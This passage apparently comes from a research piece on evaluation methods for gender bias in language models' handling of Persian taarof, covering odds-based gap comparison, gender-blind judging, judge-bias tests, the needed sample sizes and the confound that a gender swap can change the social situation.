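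Comparing gaps in percentage points can mislead when people and models have very different scores, because native speakers who nearly always give the expected response have little room for a gap. In the invented example, native speakers' odds of passing are about 1.48 times as high when a woman invites them as when a man does. If the same ratio applied to the model's 45 percent with men, it would pass 55 percent of the time with women. Measured by odds, a gap of about 10 points for the model would match the human gap, and the excess would be 5 points instead of 9. Researchers should report both calculations, especially for a model that handles taarof poorly.

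The native speakers and the model also need the same instructions, because survey answers about what is courteous are the wrong standard for judging how a model behaves in a role-play.

### Scoring replies without seeing gender

A reply may reveal the user's gender even if the judge's prompt omits it. Si and colleagues did not show their human annotators the prompts, but one of their published replies to a woman mentions "the lady trucker", which would have revealed her gender if that reply had been among the annotators' samples.

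A program can replace gendered words with neutral ones before scoring, but someone has to check the output. In one example from Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, the program that changed "John" to "Jane" also changed "you forget something" to "you don't forget something". A similar error in a taarof exchange could turn an acceptance into a refusal.

Researchers can also test the judge directly by submitting the same reply, such as "No, I couldn't trouble you", once as an answer to a woman and once as an answer to a man. Because the reply is identical, any systematic difference in the verdicts is the judge's own bias.

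What the model does and why it says it does so should receive separate scores. One judge, working from a neutral version, decides whether the model declined the invitation. Another reads the original reply and records whether it gives gender as a reason. This splits the model's invented 15-point gap into two parts:

| Out of 100 scenes | Woman invites | Man invites | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, giving gender as a reason | 12 | 1 | 11 |
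| Declined without mentioning gender | 48 | 44 | 4 |
| All that declined | 60 | 45 | 15 |

Most of this gap comes from responses that include an openly gendered reason. That would make a stereotype or a rule about contact between the sexes a more likely explanation than a general habit of doing more taarof with women, but it isn't proof, since the stated reason may not be the real one.

Equal numbers of female and male native speakers should also score a sample of the replies. If Iranian women and men disagree about a reply such as "I can't let a lady pay", a majority vote would hide the disagreement, so researchers should publish the two groups' scores separately. The sample has to be fairly large. If the model judge is wrong about 6 percent of replies, checking 400 of them would measure the difference between its error rates for women and men to within about 5 points either way. That is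 too imprecise for an excess gap of 9 points. Checking 1,600 would halve the uncertainty.

### Can anyone change gender alone?

A deeper objection to every matched pair is that changing a person's gender can also change the situation. A man who invites his male neighbour to dinner is being hospitable, but if a woman invites the same man, some Iranians may wonder whether her family will be there and what other neighbours will think. The pair then compares two different situations and cannot isolate the effect of gender.

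Yang and colleagues similarly point out that any edit to a prompt changes both the intended feature and the particular words that express it. Researchers in causal inference call this a compound treatment. Comparing the edit with a paraphrase accounts for the accidental effects of wording, but it does not resolve the objection about the dinner, because a paraphrase leaves the social situation unchanged.

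Another response is to leave out pairs in which swapping the gender changes the meaning. *EQUITRIAGE* excludes pregnancy and other conditions tied to one sex, and Xie and colleagues discarded passages in which the swap changed whom the pronoun referred to. That suits a test of whether a model ignores irrelevant information, but it would remove many of the most interesting scenes from a test of politeness. Native speakers could instead rate how much each swap alters the situation, and researchers could report results for the popcorn and private dinner scenes separately.

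A test of taarof arguably doesn't need to isolate gender, because Iranians who read the two invitations also notice everything that the change implies, and their answers already reflect it. If the model responds to the whole change as they do, the excess gap is zero. If it infers more from the word "woman" than they do, the excess gap will rightly include that error.

An excess gap does not identify which implication caused it. Researchers can test a suspected implication by addressing it explicitly in every version. For the dinner, they could add "My whole family will be there." If the gap between a woman's invitation and a man's then shrank for both the model and native speakers, concern about a man and a woman dining alone would be a likely cause. If it shrank only for native speakers, the model would probably be following a cruder rule about women.
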